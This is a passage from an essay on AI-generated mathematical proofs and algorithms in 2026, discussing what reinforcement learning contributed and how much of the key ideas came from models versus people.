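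This is a law in the most demanding sense because others could check it and then learn it. Lean had checked the proof by the time OpenAI published it, and specialists took several weeks to learn it. The gap between checking and learning can be much larger. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean. Experts confirmed within a day that the proof is valid, but no human can read it yet, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*.

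In November OpenAI released a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Working out each frequency separately from *n* measurements takes about *n*² steps. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about *n* log *n* steps by sharing intermediate results between frequencies, and nobody had improved on that for more than 60 years.

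The Fourier algorithm in OpenAI's October release beat *n* log *n* so narrowly that Aaronson did not expect anyone to use it soon. The November algorithm takes roughly *n*√(log *n*) steps, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, but the practical speedup depends on how well the algorithm runs on real hardware. OpenAI also proved a matching lower limit for methods that only add numbers and multiply them by constants.

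An algorithm of this kind is a compact rule that works on every signal, including signals unlike any in the model's training. No experiment could guarantee that a Go or Atari program works on every input.

### What reinforcement learning contributed

OpenAI's October results came from a general model, not a system built for mathematics. According to Aaronson, the company tried it on about 4,000 problems and it solved roughly 10% of them, using about three hours of heavy computing per solution. Zvi (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that most attempts used the same prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open.

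Much less is public about how the model learned. Models of this kind train first on human text and then by reinforcement learning. In 2025 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared them to AlphaGo and argued that reinforcement learning can take them beyond human writing (The Decoder, *OpenAI report suggests GPT‑5 is starting to ease scientists’ daily workloads*). OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning the October model received, which tasks earned a reward, or whether it practised on proofs that Lean checked. When the company released ten earlier proofs in the summer, Willison (2026) pointed out that it kept the model's reasoning private and did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve.

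One could measure the effect of reward by giving the same problems to the model before and after its reinforcement learning. If only the later version invented something like the code in the Unique Games proof, reward would account for much of the invention. Even then, the later version would have started with knowledge of centuries of mathematics, including the Hadamard code.

Amnon Shashua, the founder of several AI companies, calls the recent proofs an "AlphaGo Zero moment" in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*. The comparison fits the surprise they caused, but it is misleading about the learning, since AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Brown's comparison with the original AlphaGo is closer.

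AlphaTensor is cleaner evidence for *Reward is enough* because it found Strassen's method without any text from which to take the idea. But people chose the game, and every win in that game is a law. A long enough blind search in the same game would also find Strassen's method, and nobody would say that the search had acquired a concept. To show that AlphaTensor's network had acquired one, researchers would need to use probes and interventions like those used on chess networks, or test it on much larger matrices without further training.

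The choice of moves also helps explain why programs may succeed where the Nim networks failed. A learner that writes programs can use a ready-made operator for the nim-sum instead of building one in its weights. But the language's designers supplied that operator, so the learner was given part of the abstraction.

### Old ideas and human judgement

Shashua also says that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools in Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP, a result about which algebraic expressions are hard to calculate. But according to Computational Complexity, the proof uses a variant of one of Strassen's theories to split the problem into two cases, then settles them with two familiar techniques, a rank argument and a diagonalisation. Both descriptions can be right if the novelty lies in the combination. Thomas Bloom, an expert on Erdős's problems, has complained that AI proofs often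 take ideas from the literature without citing them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, he doubts that the model found its solution to the problem independently, because such models usually begin by searching for related papers.

Outside mathematics, people have supplied more of the ideas. In 2025 OpenAI published case studies of scientists who used GPT-5 to check proofs, find papers and refine hypotheses. The Decoder notes that in almost every case, people defined the problem, set the strategy and judged the results.

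A year after GPT-5, OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some had developed ideas jointly with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. The researchers also thought they were better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing, though one doubted that this would last. The agents are improving quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by October they could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models.

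The unit distance result shows that a model that reuses ideas can still find a law. Poor judgement about which directions are promising is a bigger handicap, but it matters less in mathematics, where someone else has usually chosen the problem and checking each step can reveal that an attempt has failed. No program can check whether a research question is worth asking in the way that Lean checks a proof. The successes in mathematics were also selected from thousands of attempts.

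The proofs are correct however the models found them. But these findings suggest caution about expecting the same models to form good abstractions when nobody has given them a precise question and a way to check the answer. Moshkovitz's judgement is the best evidence that a model can sometimes invent a new concept, but it concerned a problem that came with both of these.
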